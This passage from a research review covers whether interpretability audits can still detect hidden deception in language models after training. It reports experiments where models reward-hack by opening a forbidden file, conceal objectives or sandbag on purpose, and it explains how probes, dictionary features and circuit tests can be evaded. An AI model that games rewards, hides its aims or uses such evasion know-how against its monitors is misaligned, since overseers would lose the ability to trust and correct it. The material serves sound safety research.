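Wehner and Fritz also say that they can't tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or left it in place behind inoffensive answers. Their measurements couldn't have settled this. The same text classifier supplied the toxicity rate and the labels for the probes, so an inoffensive answer would have been labeled non-toxic even if the reasoning behind it was toxic. A high AUC shows that the probe could still predict the classifier's labels. An audit for hidden deception wouldn't have such a classifier to supply the labels, because the concern is a model whose answers look fine.

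### What a fresh probe recovers

Experiments in 2026 tested more directly whether a new probe can detect information that an old one no longer detects. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of monitoring after training: reusing the old probe, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear probe there, reading another layer, and having a separate model examine the text. If only the old probe fails, the information has moved but is still in that layer, whereas if all three probes there fail, it may be gone from the layer.

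One experiment trained a Qwen model on puzzles that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, within ten updates the model was opening the file every time. When a probe's score was subtracted from the reward, the model almost stopped opening it and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

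This worked whether or not the gradient ran through the probe, but the two methods affected the probe very differently. In another experiment, they trained models against probes for harmful answers and found the same pattern. The table gives balanced accuracy for the puzzle and AUROC for harmful answers. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Training | Old probe before | Old probe after | New linear probe after |
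|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, gradient through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Puzzle, no gradient through the probe | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the probe, 50 updates | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the probe, 400 updates (Mistral model only) | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

The fall to 0.30 means the old probe ended up ranking harmful answers below safe ones. A uniform shift can't reverse the ranking, so training must also have changed how the models represented harmfulness. Although the training had used only one layer, the old probes also failed at most others, so auditors couldn't have avoided the problem by using an old probe at a different layer.

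In the puzzle, the model's behaviour improved and its old probe stopped working in the same training run. A broken probe therefore doesn't prove that the model is hiding something, and a clean reading doesn't prove that the problem has been fixed.

Libon and colleagues had found the same kind of recovery. In the runs where the fixed probe had stopped flagging harmful answers, a new linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. New probes also detected harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99) in models trained against a continually updated probe.

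Fel and colleagues explain the movement with a small linear model. If training blocks the direction that encodes a piece of information, the network immediately starts building a new encoding elsewhere. The new encoding grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between that information and the network's remaining errors on its task, so more useful information comes back faster. This supports the earlier expectation that a probe for reward hacking would fail faster than a probe for a habit that earns no reward.

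A new linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one finds. In an experiment with an image model, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the linear trace of a picture's background at one layer while training continued. The old probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear one still scored above 0.98. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1, equally often, for pictures of water and always 0 for pictures of land. Its average is 0 for both groups and no single cut-off separates them, but its square separates them perfectly. Later layers of a network can compute something like that square, and in the experiment linear probes worked again two layers further on. In the harmful-answers experiment, by contrast, nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04.

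Refitting also can't help with lies that the probe never detected well. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new lie detector on their final models' activations, any change in the share of undetected lies was within the variation between runs. Their method had never trained those activations against the probe, so it probably hadn't displaced any signal that a new detector could recover.

For an audit, the main limit is the labelled examples, because refitting a probe can restore only its ability to separate examples the auditors already have. Fel and colleagues tested their puzzle probes by running the original model's transcripts, some of which showed it trying to open the file, through the retrained model. A good score shows that the retrained model still represents the difference between transcripts with and without such an attempt when it reads another model's work. It doesn't show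 that the probe would catch a new form of cheating that the retrained model had developed itself, or that the model is sound, since an honest model also has to represent dishonesty to recognise it.

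## Sparse dictionary features and neurons

Refitting a probe takes labelled examples of the problem, which auditors often don't have. A sparse autoencoder needs none, because researchers train it on activations from a large body of text and name its features only afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a strength. For feature *i*, it takes a weighted sum of the activations *a*, just as a linear probe does, and replaces negative results with zero:

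*z*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction *v*ᵢ by its strength and adding up the results:

*â* = *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

|*a* − *â*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without making the list any sparser. In the middle layers of a model, a dictionary typically has four to eight times as many features as activations, or up to 32,768 features for a layer with 4,096 activations. Some versions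 drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features for each token, commonly 32 to 150.

Suppose the brake assistant had only three activations, with values (3, 4, 0.5), and λ were 1. The dictionary has four features: "failed test" (1, 0, 0), "brakes" (0, 1, 0), "failed brake test" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "hiding a fault" (0, 0, 1). The table compares some ways to describe the activations.

| Features and strengths | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total |
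|---|---|---|---|
| "failed test" 3, "brakes" 4, "hiding a fault" 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| "failed brake test" 5, "hiding a fault" 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| "failed brake test" 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 |
| "failed brake test" 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The last description has the lowest total. The penalty favours one specific feature over two general ones, and lowers its strength from 5 to 4.5. It also removes "hiding a fault", because reporting that feature at 0.5 would add 0.5 to the penalty and reduce the error by only 0.25. The dictionary has exactly the right direction for what an auditor would most like to see, but an encoder trained on this loss would tend to leave it out because it is only weakly active.

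### Searching without naming the problem

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such a search in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent's sparse-feature tool ran 50 general prompts through a model and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then judged whether the features at each token had a common theme, and the tool discarded the tokens where they didn't.

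The tool did not require anyone to specify which behaviour to look for, but it produces a lot of output. If each prompt had 20 tokens, it would list 50,000 feature strengths before filtering. The filter therefore largely determines what the agent sees, and it could discard a real warning sign that appears among unrelated features.

The sparse features gave the agent little benefit on any type of target. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Some tools in the study surfaced relevant evidence but still didn't help, because the agent used them too little, couldn't tell the relevant evidence from the noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it.

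Human auditors had more success in the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse features, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can test audit methods on it.

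It's hard to say how much the sparse features contributed, because every team that had them also had the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later developed a tool that explains activations in plain language, and they report that agents using it could succeed at a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data.

The game didn't test how well dictionary features hold up under selection. The model had learned to conceal its objective in what it wrote, but nobody had trained it to change its dictionary feature activations. Nor did anyone retrain it using the teams' findings and have them audit it again, so the game doesn't show whether the same features would still reveal the objective after such retraining.

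In another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors never tried sparse features because training an autoencoder for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Researchers who already knew the answers later applied a published dictionary to two of the deliberately underperforming models. They found features that could be weak evidence that a model was knowingly making errors, but disagreed about whether these features would have helped the auditors.

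### Whether more readings give more resistance

The best argument for dictionaries is that they cover the whole space of activations. A probe reads only one direction, so it can miss a concept that retraining has moved to other directions. A dictionary's features and its reconstruction error add up to the original activations, so any such move must change one or the other. An unsound model can pass the audit only if the concept activates no feature with a suspicious label and harmless features don't activate in combinations that look odd.

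An unplanned search also gives developers less to train against. They can train a model to lower a probe's score, but they have no such score in advance if auditors decide what is suspicious only after reading the features.

That advantage may not last beyond the first report. Naming one feature out of 32,768 can reveal 15 bits, and in the earlier counting example the bound gave no assurance after 13 bits. To automate the search, auditors may also add up the strengths of all the suspicious features, which again gives developers a single score.

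The number of features in a sparse dictionary overstates how much an audit constrains a model, because auditors respond only to features whose labels worry them. Cundy and Gleave's sparse lie detector used 1,598 features and missed more lies than the plain probe. In a layer with 4,096 activations, even 1,598 features leave at least 2,498 directions in which the activations can move without changing any of those features' readings.

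Features also overlap. Barez and colleagues describe duplicates that encode nearly the same concept and tend to activate together. If *m* equally noisy readings have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces noise only as much as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent readings would. Thirty features with an average correlation of 0.3 are then worth about three.

Absorption is a more troublesome kind of overlap, in which a general feature stays off for some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is on. In the numerical example, "failed test" had a strength of zero even though the assistant had registered a failed test, because "failed brake test" already represented it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays off for "short" because a feature for that word is on. A general "deception" feature could stay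 off in the same way, giving a false clean even without selection. Researchers can detect absorption by looking for inputs where a probe for the same concept responds strongly and the feature doesn't. But to build the probe, they have to name the concept and label examples of it, which the dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The part the dictionary leaves unread

A dictionary's reconstruction error can matter even when it looks small. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a dictionary's reconstruction of them reduces its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This estimate was an extrapolation about the dictionaries of the time.

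The part of the activations that a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct can also contain information an auditor needs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* by training probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts unlike those it was trained on. Probes limited to a small set of sparse features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. So did linear probes trained on the reconstructed activations. These used the same method as the first probe and lacked only the reconstruction error, so the dictionary must have discarded some information about intent.

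These results count against sparse features as a starting point for detecting a known problem. They don't show which signal would last longer under retraining, because nobody retrained the model against either kind of probe. The unfamiliar prompts tested only a change in the inputs.

We can only infer the likely effect of such retraining. If developers added the strengths of suspicious features to the loss as a penalty, moving a concept into the reconstruction error would remove its penalty as completely as eliminating the concept. Auditors could watch for growth in the error, but that growth might be small. In the numerical example, the unreported "hiding a fault" component makes up only 1% of the squared length of the activations.

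### Old dictionaries and new ones

Researchers fit a dictionary to a particular model's activations, and retraining changes those activations. The sandbagging follow-up applied a dictionary made for the original Llama model to retrained versions of it, and *AuditBench* did the same. Nobody knows how much this mismatch contributed to the weak results. If retraining leads a model to represent deceit in a new way, the old dictionary may have no direction for it, and would then either spread it over unrelated features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

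Auditors could train a new dictionary each time, but it would be hard to compare with the old one. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionaries with the same design and training data often share fewer than half of their features if they start from different random values. Frequent, clear features are the most stable, and rare ones vary a lot.

Suppose an audit flags a "hiding a fault" feature, the developers retrain the assistant, and a new dictionary has no such feature. The feature will be missing if the assistant has stopped hiding faults and no longer represents the idea, but it will also be missing about half the time if the assistant still hides faults. This clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 2 (1/0.5), even with no concealment. Five new dictionaries without the feature would raise the ratio to 32 if their omissions were independent, but all five might miss a rare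 or weak concept, and the auditors would have to pay for five training runs.

Better training might not settle which dictionary is right. The activations (3, 4, 0) can be described exactly as three parts "failed test" and four parts "brakes", or as five parts "failed brake test". In classical theory, training can recover a unique set of features if their true directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold in large language models, though they describe recent attempts to fine-tune models so that it does.

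This instability might be useful to auditors. If they train a new dictionary from a secret random seed for each audit, developers can't overfit a model to that dictionary's particular features. But this wouldn't help with a concept so weak that every dictionary leaves it out.

### Reading the neurons themselves

Some researchers now think auditors could read a model's neurons instead of using a dictionary. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, called an MLP. A neuron computes one number from the activations it receives, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activations that later layers use. The model's own training determines what its neurons do, though their number is set by the architecture.

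Researchers had turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons weren't a natural unit for human understanding, since many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who worked on some of that early research, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be related. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain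 the sequence "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

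Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an auditor searching such descriptions would miss what it does.

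Other researchers dispute how far this makes models readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. An auditor of the largest model would have far more to read, even if every neuron had a clear label. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the separate concern that the results depend on the prompts researchers study, while safety work is often about novel behaviour in unexpected situations.

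Average loss is also a poor guide to rare problems, so an auditor may need a neuron that matters little on ordinary text. Suppose a deception affects one token in 10,000, and removing the weak activations erases all trace of it and raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss would rise by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice.

### Whether neurons go out of date

Neurons should avoid part of the outdated-dictionary problem, though this is an inference from how they work. These studies tested how readable neurons are, not how they hold up when developers train against them. Auditors who use neurons have no second network to refit after retraining, and no random start that changes the list of units. Within an MLP block there is also no reconstruction error, because the neurons' contributions, plus any constant offset, add up to exactly the block's output. Auditors would miss part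 of that output only if they skipped the weak neurons, as they would probably have to in a large model. Neurons also leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, so a concept could matter there without appearing clearly in any one neuron.

The labels can still go out of date, because retraining changes the weights and a neuron that used to respond to failed tests may come to respond to something else. But the neuron keeps its position in the network, so auditors can compare it before and after retraining. They can't match features this way between two separately trained dictionaries. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after researchers had fine-tuned models to have hidden behaviours. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had, and that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

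That is encouraging for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the neurons' readings could have a different effect, because it would reward the model for moving a concept to neurons with innocent labels or spreading it thinly over many. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If deception is spread out in the same way, training might need to change many neurons to conceal it, which would favour repair. But each neuron might also carry so little of the deception that small changes would bring them all below the auditor's threshold.

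Auditors could help distinguish these cases by comparing neurons before and after retraining and relabeling the ones that changed most. However, this works best for problems that arose during retraining, because the neurons responsible for a problem the earlier model already had may not have changed.

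## Circuit-level explanations

Comparing neurons before and after retraining shows auditors which parts of a model changed, but not how those parts combine to produce an answer. Circuit-level explanations are meant to show this by tracing a path from the input to the answer.

### Tracing and testing a path

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) finds such paths using a replacement model, in which sparse features take the place of the neurons in the MLP blocks. A network called a transcoder learns these features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, they predict the blocks' output, so they are meant to describe the computation itself. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms to correct the features' mistakes and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement then gives exactly the same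 output as the original model on that prompt.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature has a simple effect on later ones:

effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature's strength is the sum of the effects arriving at it, unless that sum is too low to activate it. An attribution graph shows these features and effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves 10% of the features and 80% of the explained behaviour.

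Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". After grouping features with related meanings, they found this path:

1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals more likely.
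3. "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.

They also found a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

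The researchers' method of intervening guarantees that some internal effects will match the graph, so those matches don't count as evidence for it. The researchers therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's answers.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one about Dallas. Even in those cases, their explanations covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

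Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage in a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the replacement chose the same next token as the model on 50% of a set of test prompts. In one representative graph, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input through features, while the rest started in error terms. Graphs that are small enough to read easily explain less. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. (This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.)

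Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the model being dangerous. As a rough illustration, suppose tracing finds a problem in a quarter of unsound models and never raises a false alarm. All sound models and three quarters of unsound ones would then get a clean result, so the likelihood ratio in favor of soundness would be 1/0.75, or about 1.3, before any selection against tracing.

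### What an intervention test rules out

An intervention test is harder to pass falsely than a probe. Suppose the auditors of the brake assistant conclude that it answered "yes" because it misread the test report. They replace its internal representation of "passed" with "failed", and the answer changes to "no". To pass this test, the answer has to depend on what the assistant represents about the report, so moving the activations around wouldn't be enough. A model retrained to pass would need a working path from that representation to an honest answer on the tested prompts, and a model with such a path is close to being repaired.

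However, a clean result also implies that no other path contains the fault, and testing the harmless path can't establish that. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* separates "best-case" questions, such as what a particular attention head does, from "worst-case" ones, such as whether a property exists anywhere in the model. Interventions mostly answer best-case questions, but showing that a model is clean requires answering a worst-case one.

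Interventions can also mislead auditors about what part of a model does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried no information about which capital was right. An auditor who compared them only with random neurons could easily have concluded that they carried this information.

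### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit.

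They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 matches, some for each algorithm, in which every intervention on the network had the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm. Perfect intervention results were therefore not enough to determine which algorithm the network was using.

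The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to four. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it isn't clear which trend would matter more.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model. They searched for a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit got every example right with the rest of the model's connections switched off.

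The second circuit could do the task perfectly when the other connections were off. When the first circuit's connections were removed instead, the rest of the model got only 46.2% right, about the same as guessing, even though it still contained 93% of the second circuit. Researchers would normally take this low accuracy as good evidence that the first circuit was the mechanism.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. The search may instead have created the circuits by optimising for these same two tests, selecting from about 32,500 connections to build routes that the intact model doesn't rely on. In either case, passing both tests isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

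In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. In 28 of 32 cases, changing 12 neurons made the model answer with the intermediate step, for example "Simba" instead of "Scar". In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer.

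For audits, this means that auditors can select among explanations even when the model stays the same. If 85 explanations pass and one in twenty looks innocent, anyone who keeps searching can find about four innocent ones. Auditors who stop at the first innocent explanation could clear an unsound model that nobody had retrained. Readers of a clean result therefore need to know how many explanations the auditors tried, as well as how many models the developers discarded.

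### A replacement that works differently

Explanations based on a replacement model have a further weakness, because the replacement may get the same answers as the original model by a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a model that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. The model has two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this model with as few active features as possible, and the transcoder learned almost exactly the same neurons.

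Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this whole example and output it in one step. Using the model's own method would have taken three active features, so the sparsity penalty favoured memorising. With *p* as the repeated example and *x* as the input, the feature adds

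*p* × max(0, λ(*p* · *x*) − *b*)

to the output. To see how this differs from the real mechanism, take λ = 1 and *b* = 2. On the repeated example, *p* · *x* is 3, so the feature outputs 1 in each of the first three positions, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the model outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature outputs 0.9 in all three. An auditor who looked only at the repeated example would see the right answer and a mechanism that the model doesn't have.

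This example produced a false mechanism. Omitting a real one would be worse for an audit, because the replacement could then reach a deceptive model's answer through an innocent mechanism. Olah didn't test for this kind of omission, but favoring few active features could plausibly cause it too.

Olah reduced the problem by also penalising the transcoder when small changes in the input affected its output differently from the model's. This removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

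Real language models show signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both a language model and its replacement model and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. A long path is therefore less trustworthy than a single step, unless researchers test the whole path in the original model.

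### Paths and inputs outside the test

Switching off a component can also make it look less important than it is. Earlier research on GPT-2, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found backup attention heads that stay mostly inactive until researchers disable the main ones, and then take over. If the brake assistant had such a backup, auditors could switch off the component that hides the failed test, still get the answer "yes", and might wrongly conclude that the component was harmless.

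Models often have several active paths to the same answer, even without a backup. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. One of their models had a hidden goal of pleasing biased reward models, including one that favoured chocolate in recipes. When they asked it for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". The path through the features for reward-model biases was weak, and stronger paths ran through general recipe features, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

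Parallel paths weaken the argument that hiding a circuit requires major changes. If developers penalised the "Texas" step in the Dallas example, training might only need to strengthen the existing shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The answer would stay the same, and the step that auditors were looking for would disappear. Nobody has tested this, but if deceptive behaviour has similar shortcuts, hiding the circuit behind it could be easier than removing the behaviour.

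Attribution graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a model drew on one part of a prompt rather than another. If the brake assistant deceived owners by ignoring the line that reported the failure, the graph could show an ordinary path from the rest of the report to "yes". Anthropic has since extended its method to cover attention, though it says many questions about attention circuits remain open.

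Even if researchers tested every path, their results would still depend on which inputs they chose. In causal scrubbing, for example, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if their explanation is right, and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. The inputs they choose may not include the ones that matter. If the assistant deceives on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including such a case. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the kind of data used to produce them. They recommend testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do on different data, including when it will fail.

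### Training against a circuit measure

Circuits also change during ordinary training, when nobody is selecting against them. The most studied example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes how one kind of attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. When a token appears a second time, an induction head uses this record to find the token that followed it the first time, and makes that token more likely to come next.

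*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the induction heads that appeared first in three language models with those in the finished models. The two sets shared only about a third of their combined heads. In one model, all the early heads remained, but many new ones had joined them. After retraining a model, auditors would need to trace its circuits again, because testing only the old parts could miss new ones. According to Biderman and colleagues, the general mechanism is often more stable than the parts that carry it out, although it can vary too.

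Hubinger proposed an experiment in 2022 that would test directly whether a circuit measure survives training. A copying head is an attention head that raises the score of whichever token it attends to. To measure copying, researchers take the matrix that gives the effect of attending to each token on the score of every possible next token. They then use its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. The post *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution* gives the measure as

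copying score = sum of eigenvalues / sum of their absolute values

The copying score is 1 if each token raises only its own logit, and −1 if each token only lowers its own logit. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger suggests training a small model until all its heads count as copying heads by this measure, and then studying how it works. The model might rely only on copying, or it might have learned other operations that the measure doesn't detect.

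Such operations are easy to construct. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. Attending to A raises A's score by 1, while attending to B raises B's score by 1 and A's by 10. The matrix is

| Effect on the score of | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the copying score is 1, the maximum, even though the head's main effect after attending to B is to promote A. This example proves that a false clean result is possible, but not that training would produce one.

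Nobody appears to have published this experiment, or any other that trained a model against a circuit measure and then checked whether the measure still worked. There is therefore no direct evidence that circuit-level explanations hold up better than probes under this kind of training.

*Patterning* (2026) changed the weight of particular tokens in training to encourage or suppress the induction circuit. Suppressing the relevant tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them more weight made the heads form earlier and match repeated sequences more strongly. The circuit itself changed along with the measure the researchers were targeting, as it would in a real repair. But the researchers reweighted the training data and didn't put a circuit score in the loss, so training had less opportunity to exploit flaws in the score.

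*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the other experiment, which constrained a head throughout training so that it attended only to the wrong one of two labels. The network still learned the task by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. Training can therefore find an unexpected solution when researchers block the usual one. The copying score would flag this head, because subtracting the token it attends to gives negative eigenvalues. The score might not flag a network that did the subtraction in an MLP block, because it doesn't cover those blocks.

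## Whether a full mechanistic account can be gamed

Each circuit test leaves out part of the model, such as a backup path or an MLP block, and training might move the problem there. A full mechanistic account would leave out nothing within its scope, so it might be the only kind of audit evidence that selection can't make unreliable. We have no such account of a large model to test, so the case for this rests on argument and results from very small networks.

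### Evaluating what developers understand

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger argues that checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training a model that isn't deceptive, because the checker has to catch a capable model that is trying to pass. A developer who prevents deception from arising may never face such a model. Hubinger worried that behavioural tests would become the standard and that people would equate passing them with being safe. It might then be almost impossible to get developers to put real effort into preventing deception.

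Hubinger proposes instead evaluating how well developers understand what sort of model they got and why they got it. The more capable the model proved in behavioural tests, the more understanding its developers would have to demonstrate. But Hubinger admits that nobody knows what would count as demonstrating it, and finds fault with each of the obvious candidates.

Causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations, checks only whether the explanation is sufficient, so an explanation that the whole model matters for every behaviour would pass. Regulators could instead ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations, but developers could do so by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one. Auditing games measure how good the tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model.

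Hubinger suggested two more ideas in the comments on the post. One was to require developers only to explain each failure after it happened, though this would come too late for a failure that nobody can undo. The other was to require them to remove a fault purely by deleting training data, which would show that they knew what the model had learned from which data. A reader objected that developers presumably couldn't afford to retrain a near-frontier model for each such test, and Hubinger agreed that it seemed too expensive.

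### Tools that are robust to training

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger had already described how good the tools would need to be. A tool is robust to training if it still gives correct answers after developers have trained models on its output. Suppose a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty to the loss for that output. If the tool is robust, this training can't produce a model that still cares about gold coins without the tool detecting it.

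Hubinger distinguishes eight levels of transparency, which the table arranges by what a tool can examine and what researchers can do with it.

| What the tool can examine | Inspect the finished model | Understand how training produced it | Train on the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parts of a model (best case) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Whether something exists anywhere in a model that isn't deceptive (worst case) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
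| The same, even in a deceptive model | Counted with level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Hubinger doesn't give inspecting deceptive models its own level because watching such a model develop may be the only hope of understanding it. At level 6, Hubinger would start to think that solving alignment was within reach. In 2022, progress even on level 3 was "essentially nonexistent". As an early goal, Hubinger suggested training on some measure of transparency until the training definitely removed something that models otherwise always learn.

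The probes that Fel and colleagues later trained models through clearly weren't robust in this sense.

### Why selection shouldn't matter

A full mechanistic account would avoid the problem in a different way, because it would have to reproduce the model's behaviour. Suppose auditors can express how badly a model behaves on an input *x* as a number, and they call the model safe if this number never exceeds a limit *T*. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's actual number and *A*(*x*) the number that the account predicts. The argument needs two conditions to hold for every input in the range:

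- the account matches the model within an error *e*, so |*M*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)| ≤ *e*
- the account is safe by a margin *m* that is larger than *e*, so *A*(*x*) ≤ *T* − *m*

It follows that

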